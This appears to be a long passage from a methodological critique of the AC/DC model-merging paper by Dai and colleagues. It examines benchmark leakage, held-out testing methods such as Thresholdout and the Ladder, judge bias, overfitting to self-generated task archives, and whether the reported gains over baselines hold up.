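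The search should run whenever the scientist model adds tasks. Removing copies only at the end would correct the final choice of task force, but the copies would already have influenced which models survived. The search does use benchmark information, but it is unlikely to inflate the results because it uses the questions, not the models' scores, and only removes tasks that resemble the test.

The developer needs tests to consult freely when making all remaining decisions. For AC/DC, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP would make good development tests because the archive is already linked to them through its seeds. MMLU-Pro belongs with them because it reuses many MMLU questions. A new team could hold out GPQA, BBH, Minerva and HumanEval, but Dai and colleagues have already seen results on all of these and would need private or newly written benchmarks. Holding out a model family would also help, for example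 by tuning everything on Qwen2 and then running DeepSeek once with the same settings.

Before the final test, the developer should register the analysis in a dated public document. It should list the model families, the number of runs, the answer limits, the benchmarks, the main comparison and the conditions for abandoning a run. The choice of benchmarks can affect which method comes out ahead. With three models, DNS, one of the two methods that searched on benchmark questions, had slightly higher coverage than AC/DC across all eight benchmarks, 58.4% against 58.2%. Dai and colleagues left Minerva out of their main comparison, which put AC/DC ahead by 60.8% to 60.2%. They explained that limited computing had forced them to use a short answer limit on Minerva, which is plausible. If they had registered the exclusion in advance, readers would know that they decided on it before seeing the results.

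Finally, the developer runs the held-out benchmarks once and reports every registered run, including the failures. A rehearsal on the development tests should catch most technical problems, such as answer limits that cut off a large model before it answers. If a bug still turns up in the final test, the developer can fix it and publish the scores from before and after the fix. Repeating the search takes the most compute. Three runs for each of four model families, at about 324 GPU hours per run, would take roughly 3,900 GPU hours.

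### When one look is not enough

Developers on a long project may need to use their held-out questions more than once. Two methods from 2015 limit how much they learn each time. Dwork and colleagues developed one of them, Thresholdout, for checking many results against the same held-out data. It requires two sets of questions of the same kind, such as random halves of one benchmark. Developers can study the development half freely, while a program controls access to the held-out half.

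For each version of the method, the program compares the scores on the two halves. If the gap is below a threshold, it returns the development score, which the developer already knows. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold, because without it the developer could work out the held-out score by submitting slightly different versions until the response changed. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

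In the following invented example, each half has 2,000 questions and the threshold is 4 points before noise.

| Version | Development score | Held-out score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 70.0 |
| B | 76.0 | 70.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 71.0 |
| C | 71.5 | 72.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 71.5 |

For A and C, the developer learns only that the development score was roughly right. B looked like an improvement of 6 points, but most of that was overfitting to the development half, so the program returns B's held-out score plus 0.5 points of noise and reduces the budget by one. Because answers like those for A and C reveal so little, the developer can use the held-out half for a very large number of checks, provided that few of them uncover overfitting.

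Thresholdout would not work with the synthetic archive as one half and MMLU as the other, because they contain different kinds of task. Large gaps would appear even without overfitting and quickly use up the budget. Thresholdout is also too coarse for leads as small as AC/DC's. With 2,000 questions in each half and scores around 70%, chance alone produces gaps with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so noise would often exceed a threshold much below 4 points. Lowering the threshold to 1 point with the same protection would require sixteen times as many questions, or 32,000 in each half, which is more than twice the size of MMLU's test set.

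The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is simpler and suits a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is the best so far. It displays a new score only if that score beats the current best by at least a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. If the step is 1 point and four successive versions score 67.9, 68.6, 69.3 and 69.8, the developer sees 68, 68, 69 and 69.

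This blocks the trick of submitting many random answer sheets and combining the lucky ones, because the developer can no longer see which sheets did slightly better than others. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best displayed score is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, even if each submission depends on the earlier responses. On a test of 2,000 questions, going from 80 submissions to 8,000 multiplies this limit by about 1.1, compared with 10 for the ordinary worst case. They also describe a version that needs no fixed step and instead requires each improvement to be statistically significant.

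A Ladder with a step of 2 points would not have shown the benefit of dropping AC/DC's code seed. It would have displayed the four-seed average of 67.9 as 68, and the 69.3 without the code seed would not have changed that display. The researchers would then have had to choose the seeds for some other reason.

Both methods limit what a developer can learn from scores, but they don't address contaminated models or seed tasks taken from a benchmark. They also work only if the developer cannot bypass them. Anyone can download MMLU and its answers, so a team that wants this protection has to give the held-out questions to a colleague or an outside evaluator and agree to see only what the program returns.

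## Overfitting to the synthetic tasks

A search that doesn't use a benchmark still optimises a measure. In AC/DC, the archive determines which models survive each of the 50 generations and which of the 80 candidates join the task force, so Goodhart's law applies to the archive.

The earlier limit on selection error covers only chance gains on particular tasks. Models can also score higher by fitting something many of the tasks share, such as the judge's preferences or the scientist model's mistakes. Those gains would carry over to any number of new tasks from the same source, but not to benchmarks from elsewhere.

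### Pleasing the judge

One archive task asks for a proof of Bertrand's postulate, which states that for every whole number n above 1, there is a prime number between n and 2n. A merged Qwen2.5 model wrote that 2 × n! − 1 has no prime factor up to n, and so must have one between n and 2n. That doesn't follow, because for n = 4 the number is 47, which is prime and greater than 8.

Dai and colleagues nevertheless list this task among those that a merged model solved and all three seed models failed. One of those seeds, the programming specialist, had answered with code that checks individual values of n and a note that this was not a proof. On this task, the search therefore rewarded a false proof presented as certain over a partial answer with its limits stated.

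According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), one known weakness of model judges is that they may overlook errors in the reasoning and look only at the final result. In a proof task, the final result is the statement given in the question, so it always looks right. Fake references also sway model judges, which matters for tasks like the position paper on genetic engineering.

Many judges also favour related or similar models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were often small but could still change rankings when all the models scored well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 9 judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. *Who Judges Matters*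 (2026) cautions that simple comparisons of this kind can mistake real differences in quality for bias.

Family preference probably does less harm in AC/DC than on a public leaderboard, because all the candidates in a run descend from the same seeds. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could still favour merges that write more like it does over merges that take more from the specialists.

An LLM judge may also underrate difficult tasks. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) asked a Qwen judge to rate problems from the MATH benchmark, all of which deserved full marks. For harder problems, the judge wrote longer analyses with more mistakes and gave lower ratings. Harder tasks count most in AC/DC's survival rule.

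### A task writer's blind spots

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain from taking tests they wrote themselves. Seven models each wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers calculated a relative score by dividing each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. Models' relative scores were higher on their own tests than on a human-written benchmark, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averages 60%, a gain of 0.103 is about 6 percentage points of accuracy.

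They then separated three possible causes. When a model only reworded human-written mathematics questions, its relative score rose by about 0.02. When it supplied the questions but another model reworded and answered them, the gain was also about 0.02. But when it supplied the answer key for human-written questions, the gain was 0.09. A model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test, so its wrong answer matches the key and is marked correct.

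AC/DC's scientist model does not take its own test, but most of the candidates are smaller Qwen models that may share its misconceptions. Scoring code avoids some errors by calculating the answer, but the scientist model writes that code too. The scientist model also acts as a judge, which adds to the risk. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes bias in writing a test from bias in grading it, and warns that the two may compound when one model does both.

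Other studies found little or no family advantage. *DevBench* (2026) generated 684 programming problems with each of three models from different companies. Models did not do significantly better on problems written by their own family, and the models ranked similarly on all three sets, with correlations of at least 0.91. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), none of four model families scored highest on a benchmark it had generated.

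Better answer keys might explain the difference, since wrong keys caused most of the bias that Yuan and colleagues measured. Programming problems with working tests leave less room for a shared misconception, and *DevBench* also used human review, which AC/DC lacks during the search.

Comparing model families can also miss other biases. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models to build its problems. Filtering out easy problems hurt a smaller Qwen model more than the DeepSeek models, while a review by another DeepSeek model helped OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The researchers concluded that any bias towards DeepSeek was minimal, but these steps changed the models' relative scores.

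### Faulty tasks that survive the filter

Two more of AC/DC's published tasks have faulty criteria. In one, agent A puts a ball in a box and tells agent B about it, and agent C later opens the box and sees the ball. The criteria require the answer to state that A and B both know that C knows, although nothing suggests that either saw C open the box. A careful model should therefore fail this task, but a model can pass by assuming that everyone knows everything.

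The other task has two versions, one on the chemistry of water and one on its role in photosynthesis. The judge always receives the criteria for both. A model that answers only the chemistry question may lose the point for leaving out photosynthesis, so the task can reward models for adding unrequested information.

AC/DC filters out tasks that no model solves. This removes tasks with wrong answer keys that no model matches, but those do little harm. The more harmful faulty tasks remain because at least one model scored on them, sometimes by making the same mistake that is in the answer key.

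Models can also get credit for lucky guesses. If 16 models guess independently at a four-option question that none of them understands, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be right. Related models often guess alike, which lowers that chance. On average about four of the 16 will be right, so the task will have a weight of around 0.75 in the survival rule. The models answer archive tasks at temperature 0, which makes their answers nearly repeatable, so a lucky model will probably get credit for the same guess again in the final selection. One of AC/DC's seed tasks is a four-option question, so the archive may well contain others.

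The filter also makes high coverage of new tasks less impressive. A task enters the archive only after at least one model in the population has solved it, so the population's coverage of newly accepted tasks is always 100%, however weak the models are.

### How selection separates the two scores

Researchers have studied this problem most closely with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They generated many answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest proxy score and measured its gold score.

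They measured the strength of this selection by how far the winners' distribution had moved from that of ordinary answers. For the best of $n$ independent candidates, this distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The derivation gives each candidate a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. An ordinary candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, but the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The formula is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the winners, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It gives 1.2 nats for the best of 8 candidates, 3.4 for the best of 80, and 10 for the best of 60,000.

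With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score in their experiments followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The best of 80 answers then has a gold score of 1.16, and the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, more answers lower the gold score. With 60,000 answers it is back to 1.16, although the winner's proxy score is much higher.

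A fall in the gold score suggests that the search is exploiting a systematic flaw in the proxy. If the proxy differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall.

The figure of 3.4 nats would apply to AC/DC only if a developer picked the best of 80 independent models. Fifty generations of selection increase the selection pressure, and similarities between the models reduce it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with two possible outcomes, in which the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ gets. A pool of 80 candidates consisting of copies of two models would be similar. Nobody has measured the divergence for AC/DC, but doubling a large pool of independent candidates would add only about 0.7 nats.

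Later research examined how the amount of data affects this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the limit on the divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, stronger optimisation stops helping unless the proxy improves. If the same rule held for archives, more tasks would help only slowly: doubling $\log M$ from its value at 1,000 tasks would require a million. An archive is not a trained reward model, so this is only an analogy.

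*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on clinical questions, using a model judge to score its answers against a list of criteria. The model's score for covering the required points rose by 5 points, but its score for appropriateness, measured on criteria not used in training, fell by 28. Given no criteria, judges from two other model families also preferred the answers the model gave before this training. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss, so checking with a related judge would have understated the damage.

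### Archive gains and benchmark gains

A developer should therefore look for archive scores that keep rising while held-out scores stay flat or fall. Rising archive scores alone are not very informative, because the search selects for them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this problem by grading the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge always scores 5 points higher, the two curves will stay 5 points apart, so a constant difference between the judges cannot explain a gap that widens during training.

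Dai and colleagues did not publish both curves for AC/DC, but they published archive results for each model family. In the table below, the average archive gain compares the mean fitness of the three fittest merged models with that of the three seeds. The next column compares only the best merged model with the best seed. The last column gives the eight-model task force's lead over the control in benchmark coverage.

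| Model family | Average archive gain | Best merged model against best seed | Benchmark lead over control, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | +78.7% | +21.2% | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek | +37.3% | −5.4% | +7.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | +19.0% | +13.0% | +0.61 |
| Qwen3 | +16.7% | +10.5% | +1.54 |

Qwen2 had the largest archive gain and is the only family that trailed its control. Ranking the families by how much the best merged model improved on the best seed gives opposite orders on the archive and the benchmarks. This could be a sign of overfitting to the archive, but the evidence is weak.

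The correlation between the average archive gain and the benchmark lead is about −0.3. With four points, it would have to be beyond ±0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual level. An exact reversal of four items happens by chance one time in 24, and the second comparison is one of several that a reader could try.

The columns also have different baselines. Qwen2's 78.7% is large partly because two of its seeds did very badly on the archive, with an average fitness of about 26% compared with 51% for the best seed. The benchmark lead instead compares eight models with eight attempts by the general seed model alone. DeepSeek's control was weak in mathematics and programming, which made it easier for a task force to beat. Each family also had its own archive, so the archive gains weren't measured on the same test.

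Other results suggest that the archive remained a useful guide. Dai and colleagues report that average performance on MMLU and MMLU-Pro kept improving through generation 50. Across the four families, eight-model task forces chosen for archive coverage reached 68.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for the eight fittest models and 65.7% for eight chosen at random. If the search had adapted only to quirks of the archive, task forces chosen for archive coverage should not have beaten random ones by 2.5 points. Most likely, only part of the archive gain carried over to the benchmarks.

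### Whether a changing archive helps

A changing archive of tasks is harder to overfit than a fixed one, because a model that succeeds on 250 tasks through luck will lose its advantage when new tasks replace them. This protects against overfitting to particular tasks during the search, but much less against faults that persist from one batch to the next. Such faults can persist because AC/DC uses the same scientist model, judge and instructions throughout. Its final selection also reuses the old tasks.

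Dai and colleagues compared a changing archive with a static one on Qwen2.5 models. With eight models, coverage averaged 67.93% for the changing archive and 64.31% for the static one. With three models, the averages were 60.27% and 60.16%. But the static scores came from the task force at generation 5 of an existing run, just before the first update to the tasks, rather than from a full search. The researchers assumed that further search on the same tasks would have added little.

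That task force came from about 40 merges, while the final one came from about 400. That task force also came from a smaller pool, probably about 16 saved models instead of 80. The extra 3.6 points could therefore come from the longer search, the larger pool, the new tasks or all three.

The researchers support their assumption by pointing out that AC/DC kept adding new models over time, whereas a search on a fixed set of benchmark questions added fewer and fewer. But new tasks can reorder the models and let new ones in even if no model's general ability has improved. A fair comparison would run both versions for 50 generations with the same number of merges. A third run could use a fixed archive of 1,000 tasks from the start, to separate the benefit of changing tasks from the benefit of having more of them.

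Changing the tasks can also cause problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that the training questions R-Zero writes for itself became harder mainly because they got longer, not because they required deeper reasoning. *DecoEvo* revises both a model's instructions and its grading criteria. If the model's own score decided which new criteria to keep, apparent progress could come from easier grading, so *DecoEvo* chooses criteria by how well they cover the request and distinguish between answers.

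AC/DC is exposed to some of this because it requests easier tasks when the current models fail. A fitness of 60% at generation 50 may therefore mean something different from 60% at generation 10. *EVE* (2026) describes how systems that train on their own answers can accumulate errors as the answer keys get worse, and uses code to calculate the answers instead. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), however, self-made answer keys became more accurate over three rounds. AC/DC avoids this feedback loop because its scientist model is fixed and does not learn from the candidates, but that model's blind spots also stay the same throughout.

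### A second archive for checking

The most direct check is a second archive that never influences the search. A scientist model from another family should write it, starting from different seed tasks, and a judge from another family should grade the answers. The developer should use models from outside the run to filter out unsolvable tasks, because filtering with the candidates would tie the archive to their abilities.

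Every fifth generation, when AC/DC saves its models, the developer would select a task force on the main archive and test it on both archives. Both tests need a fixed set of tasks so that scores are comparable over time. For the main archive, the developer could use the final version and retest earlier saves on it after the run. If coverage of the main archive rises from 80% to 88% while coverage of the second rises from 70% to 71%, most of the improvement is specific to the main archive. The comparison should also include the general seed model with the same number of attempts, in case one archive is harder.

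Dai and colleagues already have the material for a partial check. Their four main runs each produced an archive of 1,005 to 1,117 tasks, all written by the same scientist model. Testing the Qwen2 task force on the DeepSeek archive would show how much of its advantage depends on the tasks in its own archive. Testing it on the 555 tasks written by Qwen3-235B would also change the task writer. If its lead over the general seed model holds on the first test but shrinks on the second, the models have probably adapted to the original writer. Both writers are Qwen models, so a third archive of tasks written by another company's model would be better.

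Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one judge's preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each of five judges, and the choice of judge alone made a substantial difference to the results. Averaging the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, but giving confident judges more weight and discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge alone. AC/DC could alternate between judges from different families and remove tasks on which they often disagree.

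Several judges can still share the same bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that combining judges reduces the variation between them but not their shared biases. People should therefore check a sample of the judged answers, particularly on tasks that only one or two models pass, because these tasks can decide which models get the last places in the task force.

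A developer can also use the second archive to decide when to stop. They might end the search once the second score has failed to improve for three saves in a row, and go back to the save where that score was best. Waiting for three saves reduces the risk of stopping because of noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a common alternative, penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

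Stopping early requires deciding which abilities matter most. In the static-archive comparison, the three-model task force from generation 5 covered 51.5% of Minerva, while the final task forces averaged 40.7% but did better on the other six benchmarks. A developer who wanted a mathematics model should therefore have stopped at generation 5, while one who wanted general knowledge should have continued. The mix of tasks in the second archive needs to match the intended use. Once a developer has used that archive to help decide when to stop, it is part of the selection set, and the final grade has to come from a benchmark that played no part in the search.

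## Comparing held-out results with the right baselines

On average, AC/DC's eight-model task forces cover 71.1% of the questions in the eight public benchmarks. That figure alone doesn't show that the archive was a good guide to choosing models, because the seed models may already have been strong, and any model covers more questions with eight attempts than with one. Separating these explanations takes several comparisons, each holding different factors constant.

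| Question | Compare the task force with | Keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Does choosing by archive results help? | Sets chosen from the same pool by other rules | Pool, number of models |
| Does a varied set beat one model? | The control baseline | Attempts per question |
| Do merging and search add anything? | The seed models, sampled repeatedly | Attempts per question |
| Can small models replace a large one? | The large model | Computing per question, one final answer each |
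| Is it better to avoid benchmarks when choosing? | Sets chosen on benchmark questions | Pool, selection rule, number of tasks |

### Sets chosen from one pool

Dai and colleagues chose task forces from each family's pool in three ways: by archive coverage, by fitness and at random. They averaged the results over four model families and seven benchmarks, leaving out Minerva. The coverage figures match the paper's short-answer results for those benchmarks, so the control's average under the same conditions belongs in the same table.

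| How the set was chosen | Three models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest archive coverage | 60.47 | 68.24 |
| Highest fitness | 59.94 | 67.44 |
| At random | 57.38 | 65.74 |
| Control (one general model) | 58.72 | 66.75 |

With eight models, choosing by coverage gained 2.5 points over choosing at random, and choosing by fitness gained 1.7. About two-thirds of the coverage gain therefore came from picking good models, and the rest came from picking models that complement each other. With three models, complementary skills accounted for only 0.5 of the 3.1 points gained. Coverage had a larger advantage over fitness with eight models, possibly because larger sets have more overlap to avoid.

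Task forces picked at random from the saved models did worse than the control, by 1.3 points with three models and 1.0 with eight, even though each saved model had survived at least one round of selection during the search. Task forces chosen by archive coverage beat the control by about 1.5 points or more. This contrast is the best evidence in the paper that results on self-generated tasks can guide the choice of models for other tests, though some of the advantage may come from the seed tasks taken from GSM8K and MBPP.

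The researchers don't say how many random sets they drew. If they drew only one per family and size, part of the gap could be luck. They could check this with little extra computation, because users who follow the default instructions for Sakana AI's code test every saved model on the benchmarks. Once those answers are stored, the researchers could compute the coverage of 1,000 random sets in seconds and count how many beat the set chosen on the archive.

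*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) follows this pattern in comparing ways to find the best model in a large collection. Its experiments use four fixed pools, give every method the same number of test queries and repeat each search 100 times.

### One model with the same number of attempts

Extra attempts can only raise coverage, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that a model can't solve some questions however often it tries. Suppose a general model has an even chance of solving each of 60 questions and can never solve another 40. On average, it covers 52.5 questions with three attempts and 59.8 with eight, and it can never cover more than 60. After eight attempts, adding a different model that solves a few of the other 40 would raise coverage more than any number of extra attempts.

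The next table gives coverage on all eight benchmarks with eight attempts, this time with the longer answer limit for mathematics and programming. The seed-model column shows a baseline that divides the eight attempts among the three seed models.

| Model family | Control | Seed models | AC/DC | Benchmarks where AC/DC beat control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 71.19 | 72.86 | 70.15 | 1 of 8 |
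| Qwen2.5 | 74.43 | 75.48 | 75.04 | 5 of 8 |
| Qwen3 | 77.26 | 79.57 | 78.80 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek | 53.33 | 53.63 | 60.37 | 6 of 8 |
| Llama 3 | 65.53 | not reported | 61.44 | 1 of 8 |

AC/DC's average lead over the control is 2.04 points without Llama 3 and about 0.8 points with it. But across the five families, AC/DC won 20 of the 40 individual comparisons and lost 20, and the median difference is close to zero.

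DeepSeek's task force beat its control by 29.1 points on Minerva and 17.4 on MBPP, and these two gains make up 71% of the four-family total. The average lead across the other 30 comparisons is 0.6 points. AC/DC may greatly improve a general model that is weak at mathematics and programming, but the Qwen results suggest a gain of perhaps a point, or none, for a model that is already good at both.

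If the task forces solved many questions that the general model never could, their lead should tend to grow as the control approached its ceiling. When the number of attempts rose from three to eight, the lead grew from 0.4 to 0.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5 for Qwen3. It shrank from 9.4 to 7.0 for DeepSeek, and the Qwen2 and Llama 3 task forces fell further behind their controls.

Other researchers have also found repeated sampling hard to beat. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) divides a training budget among several adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. With a small Qwen2.5 model, pools of two and four adapters covered 88.8% and 89.5% of the questions in a set of mathematics benchmarks, while the untrained base model covered 89.6%. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that, on many benchmarks, combining repeated answers from one strong model into a single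 answer worked better than combining answers from different models, especially when the models differed in quality.

An ensemble can still pass this test. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) describes a method that shows an ensemble the same candidate answers in a different arrangement and combines the results. To check whether extra computing explained the gain, the researchers also ran the ensemble a second time with the original arrangement. That raised accuracy by 0.37 points for ensembles of smaller models and 0.26 for larger ones, compared with 1.14 and 0.76 for the new arrangements.

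### The seed models with the same number of attempts

Unlike the task force, the control cannot draw on the mathematics and programming specialists. A developer should therefore compare the task force with all three seeds to learn whether 50 generations of merging and selection were worthwhile. Any contamination in a specialist can then raise the scores of both the task force and the seeds.

The three-model task forces beat a baseline of one answer from each seed by 4.0 points on average across the four main families. But this baseline is weak, because two of its three answers come from specialists that often do poorly outside their fields. The control also beat it in three of the four families.

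The eight-attempt version uses three answers from the general model, three from the programming model and two from the mathematics model. It beat AC/DC by 2.7 points for Qwen2, 0.4 for Qwen2.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3. In those three families, a developer would have got higher coverage by sampling the seed models again than by running a search that took about 324 GPU hours. AC/DC led by 6.7 points for DeepSeek and by 0.7 points on average across the four families.

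Dai and colleagues object that the 3-3-2 split is arbitrary and manually tuned, and that the comparison mixes up extra sampling with discovering new models. The split did use some benchmark information, since the programming models got the extra attempt because they had scored well on more benchmarks. But 3-3-2 is as close to even as eight attempts allow, so there was little to tune. The objection about sampling has less force because both sides have eight attempts, so the comparison shows whether those attempts are better used on new models than on old ones.

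One of the seed models' scores looks wrong. The Qwen3 seed models covered 95.4% of MBPP, compared with 86.0% for AC/DC and 81.6% for the control. If that score is right, going from three answers to eight solved three-quarters of the problems that the three answers had missed. In the other families, the extra answers solved only a fifth to a quarter.

A misprint for 85.4 would explain it, although the published average was calculated with the higher number. With 85.4, the seeds' Qwen3 average would fall to 78.3%, slightly below AC/DC's. Leaving out MBPP also puts AC/DC ahead, by 77.8% to 77.3%. The paper's tables contain at least one other apparent error. The DeepSeek control's best-of-three score on Minerva is 42.7%, but its coverage with three answers is only 22.9%, and a best-of-three score cannot exceed coverage on the same answers. Checking the stored outputs would resolve both discrepancies.

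The results also depended on the type of test. AC/DC beat the resampled seeds on all four open-ended benchmarks for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, though the short limit on answer length in those tests may have helped. On the four mathematics and programming benchmarks, the seeds scored higher in every comparison for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Merging may have produced better generalists while somewhat weakening the specialists' best skills.

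DeepSeek is the exception, and its seeds may have been at a disadvantage. Its programming seed is a base model not trained to follow instructions. One answer from each seed covered 55.0% of GSM8K, while three answers from the general model alone covered 74.2%. One of the seeds is a mathematics specialist, so the low coverage is probably because many of its answers were not in the form the scoring program expected. Merging with a chat model could have fixed that, which would be a real benefit, but prompts written for each specialist might have done the same without a search.

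### Single answers from larger models

In the paper's comparisons with larger models, the eight-model task forces beat the largest model tested in each family by an average of 10.2 points in coverage, and GPT-4o by 3.0. The larger models answered each question once, while the task forces had eight attempts.

The control, which asked a small model the same question eight times with no merging or search, beat the larger models by 8.2 points and GPT-4o by 1.0. About four-fifths of the full method's lead over the larger models therefore came from the extra attempts.

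*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) is more careful about a similar comparison. It measures how much of the variety in people's answers to open-ended questions language models can reproduce. When the researchers pooled ten model configurations, they first kept the total number of answers the same by dividing it among the configurations. They also reported the result of keeping every answer, but labelled it descriptive because the models then had ten times as many answers as the people.

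Dai and colleagues argue that the task forces are efficient because they have fewer parameters in total. Three 7-billion-parameter models have only 29% as many parameters as one 72-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3, however, the larger model uses only about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, while eight 14-billion-parameter models together use 112 billion. The larger model could therefore answer about five times for the same amount of computing per token.

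A fair test would give both sides the same computing budget and require one final answer from each. The paper's best-of-N results meet the second condition. In those results, the eight-model task forces scored 0.2 points lower than the larger models across five families, before counting the selector's computing.

Beating GPT-4o would mean little even in a fair test, because OpenAI released it in 2024 and has since replaced it with much stronger models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so nobody can check whether the task forces use fewer parameters.

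### Task forces selected on benchmark questions

Dai and colleagues also compared AC/DC with the two methods that searched on benchmark questions, CycleQD and Dominated Novelty Search (DNS). This comparison comes closest to testing whether a developer should avoid benchmarks when choosing models. All three methods started from the same Qwen2 seeds. The table gives each method's coverage of each benchmark.

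| Benchmark | AC/DC, three | DNS, three | CycleQD, three | AC/DC, eight | DNS, eight | CycleQD, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (open-ended) | 55.42 | 52.26 | 51.94 | 66.78 | 62.37 | 60.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (open-ended) | 51.28 | 48.98 | 48.43 | 62.72 | 59.69 | 57.49 |
| GPQA (open-ended) | 10.07 | 9.40 | 9.06 | 15.77 | 14.77 | 13.76 |
| BBH (open-ended) | 69.44 | 69.08 | 67.40 | 81.67 | 79.33 | 78.82 |
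| GSM8K | 90.00 | 90.37 | 91.81 | 95.07 | 93.03 | 93.71 |
| Minerva | 39.88 | 45.88 | 46.08 | 51.86 | 54.38 | 51.52 |
| HumanEval | 84.15 | 84.15 | 83.54 | 88.41 | 86.59 | 85.37 |
| MBPP | 65.40 | 67.00 | 66.80 | 72.60 | 69.60 | 68.60 |
| Average | 58.21 | 58.39 | 58.13 | 66.86 | 64.97 | 63.68 |

With three models, DNS and CycleQD did better than AC/DC on GSM8K and MBPP, the benchmarks they had used in their search, and worse on the four open-ended benchmarks. The three overall averages were within 0.3 points of each other. With eight models, AC/DC was ahead even on GSM8K and MBPP, and its overall average was 1.9 points higher than that of DNS and 3.2 points higher than that of CycleQD.

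AC/DC's result with eight models is encouraging, but its rivals, CycleQD and DNS, are weak baselines. Under the same answer limits, eight samples from the general Qwen2 model averaged 66.7%, only 0.1 points below AC/DC and well above both rivals. This control also beat the rivals on GSM8K (95.7%) and MBPP (70.6%), so whatever CycleQD and DNS had learned from those benchmarks helped less with eight models than sampling the general model eight times.

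The methods differ in the number and variety of their tasks as well as the source. The rival methods used 200 fixed questions, while AC/DC's archive grew to about 1,000 tasks. Half of the rival methods' questions tested operating-system commands and databases, which none of the eight benchmarks cover. AC/DC's tasks were much more varied. Their variety or number might have been enough for AC/DC to win even if the tasks had come from benchmarks.

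The selection rules differed too. AC/DC chose the set with the highest coverage from models saved throughout the search. For CycleQD, the researchers took the two best models for each of the four tasks, and for DNS they took the models with the highest novelty scores. Neither rule measures what the eight models can solve together, and CycleQD's two best models for a task may be near-copies. This could explain why CycleQD and DNS kept up with AC/DC when each set had three models but fell behind when each had eight.

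CycleQD may also have had too short a search. Kuroki and colleagues originally gave it 400 merges per task. If CycleQD had the same 400 or so merges as AC/DC in this comparison, it had only about 100 for each of its four tasks. An equal budget is reasonable in a comparison, but it may understate how well CycleQD can perform.

Dai and colleagues could separate the effects of some of these differences by choosing an AC/DC task force using only 200 random archive tasks, and choosing the rivals' task forces by their coverage of the 200 benchmark questions. If AC/DC's lead disappeared, the number of tasks or the selection rule would explain it better than the source of the tasks.

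### Benchmarks, families and runs

Dai and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether their leads could be due to chance. They first rescaled each benchmark so that the lowest score of any method and family became 0 and the highest became 1. For the overall comparison with the control, they had 32 differences, one for each combination of four families and eight benchmarks. They drew 32 values at random from these differences, with replacement, and averaged them, then repeated this 50,000 times. With eight models, 1.75% of the averages were zero or below, so they reported a p-value of 0.0175.

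The calculation wrongly treats the 32 differences as independent. A family's eight differences all depend on the same task force, so if the models merge badly, most of the differences fall together, as happened with Llama 3. Treating each family as one observation gives an average lead of 2.0 points with a standard error of about 1.7. Including Llama 3 reduces the lead to 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Neither lead is distinguishable from zero.

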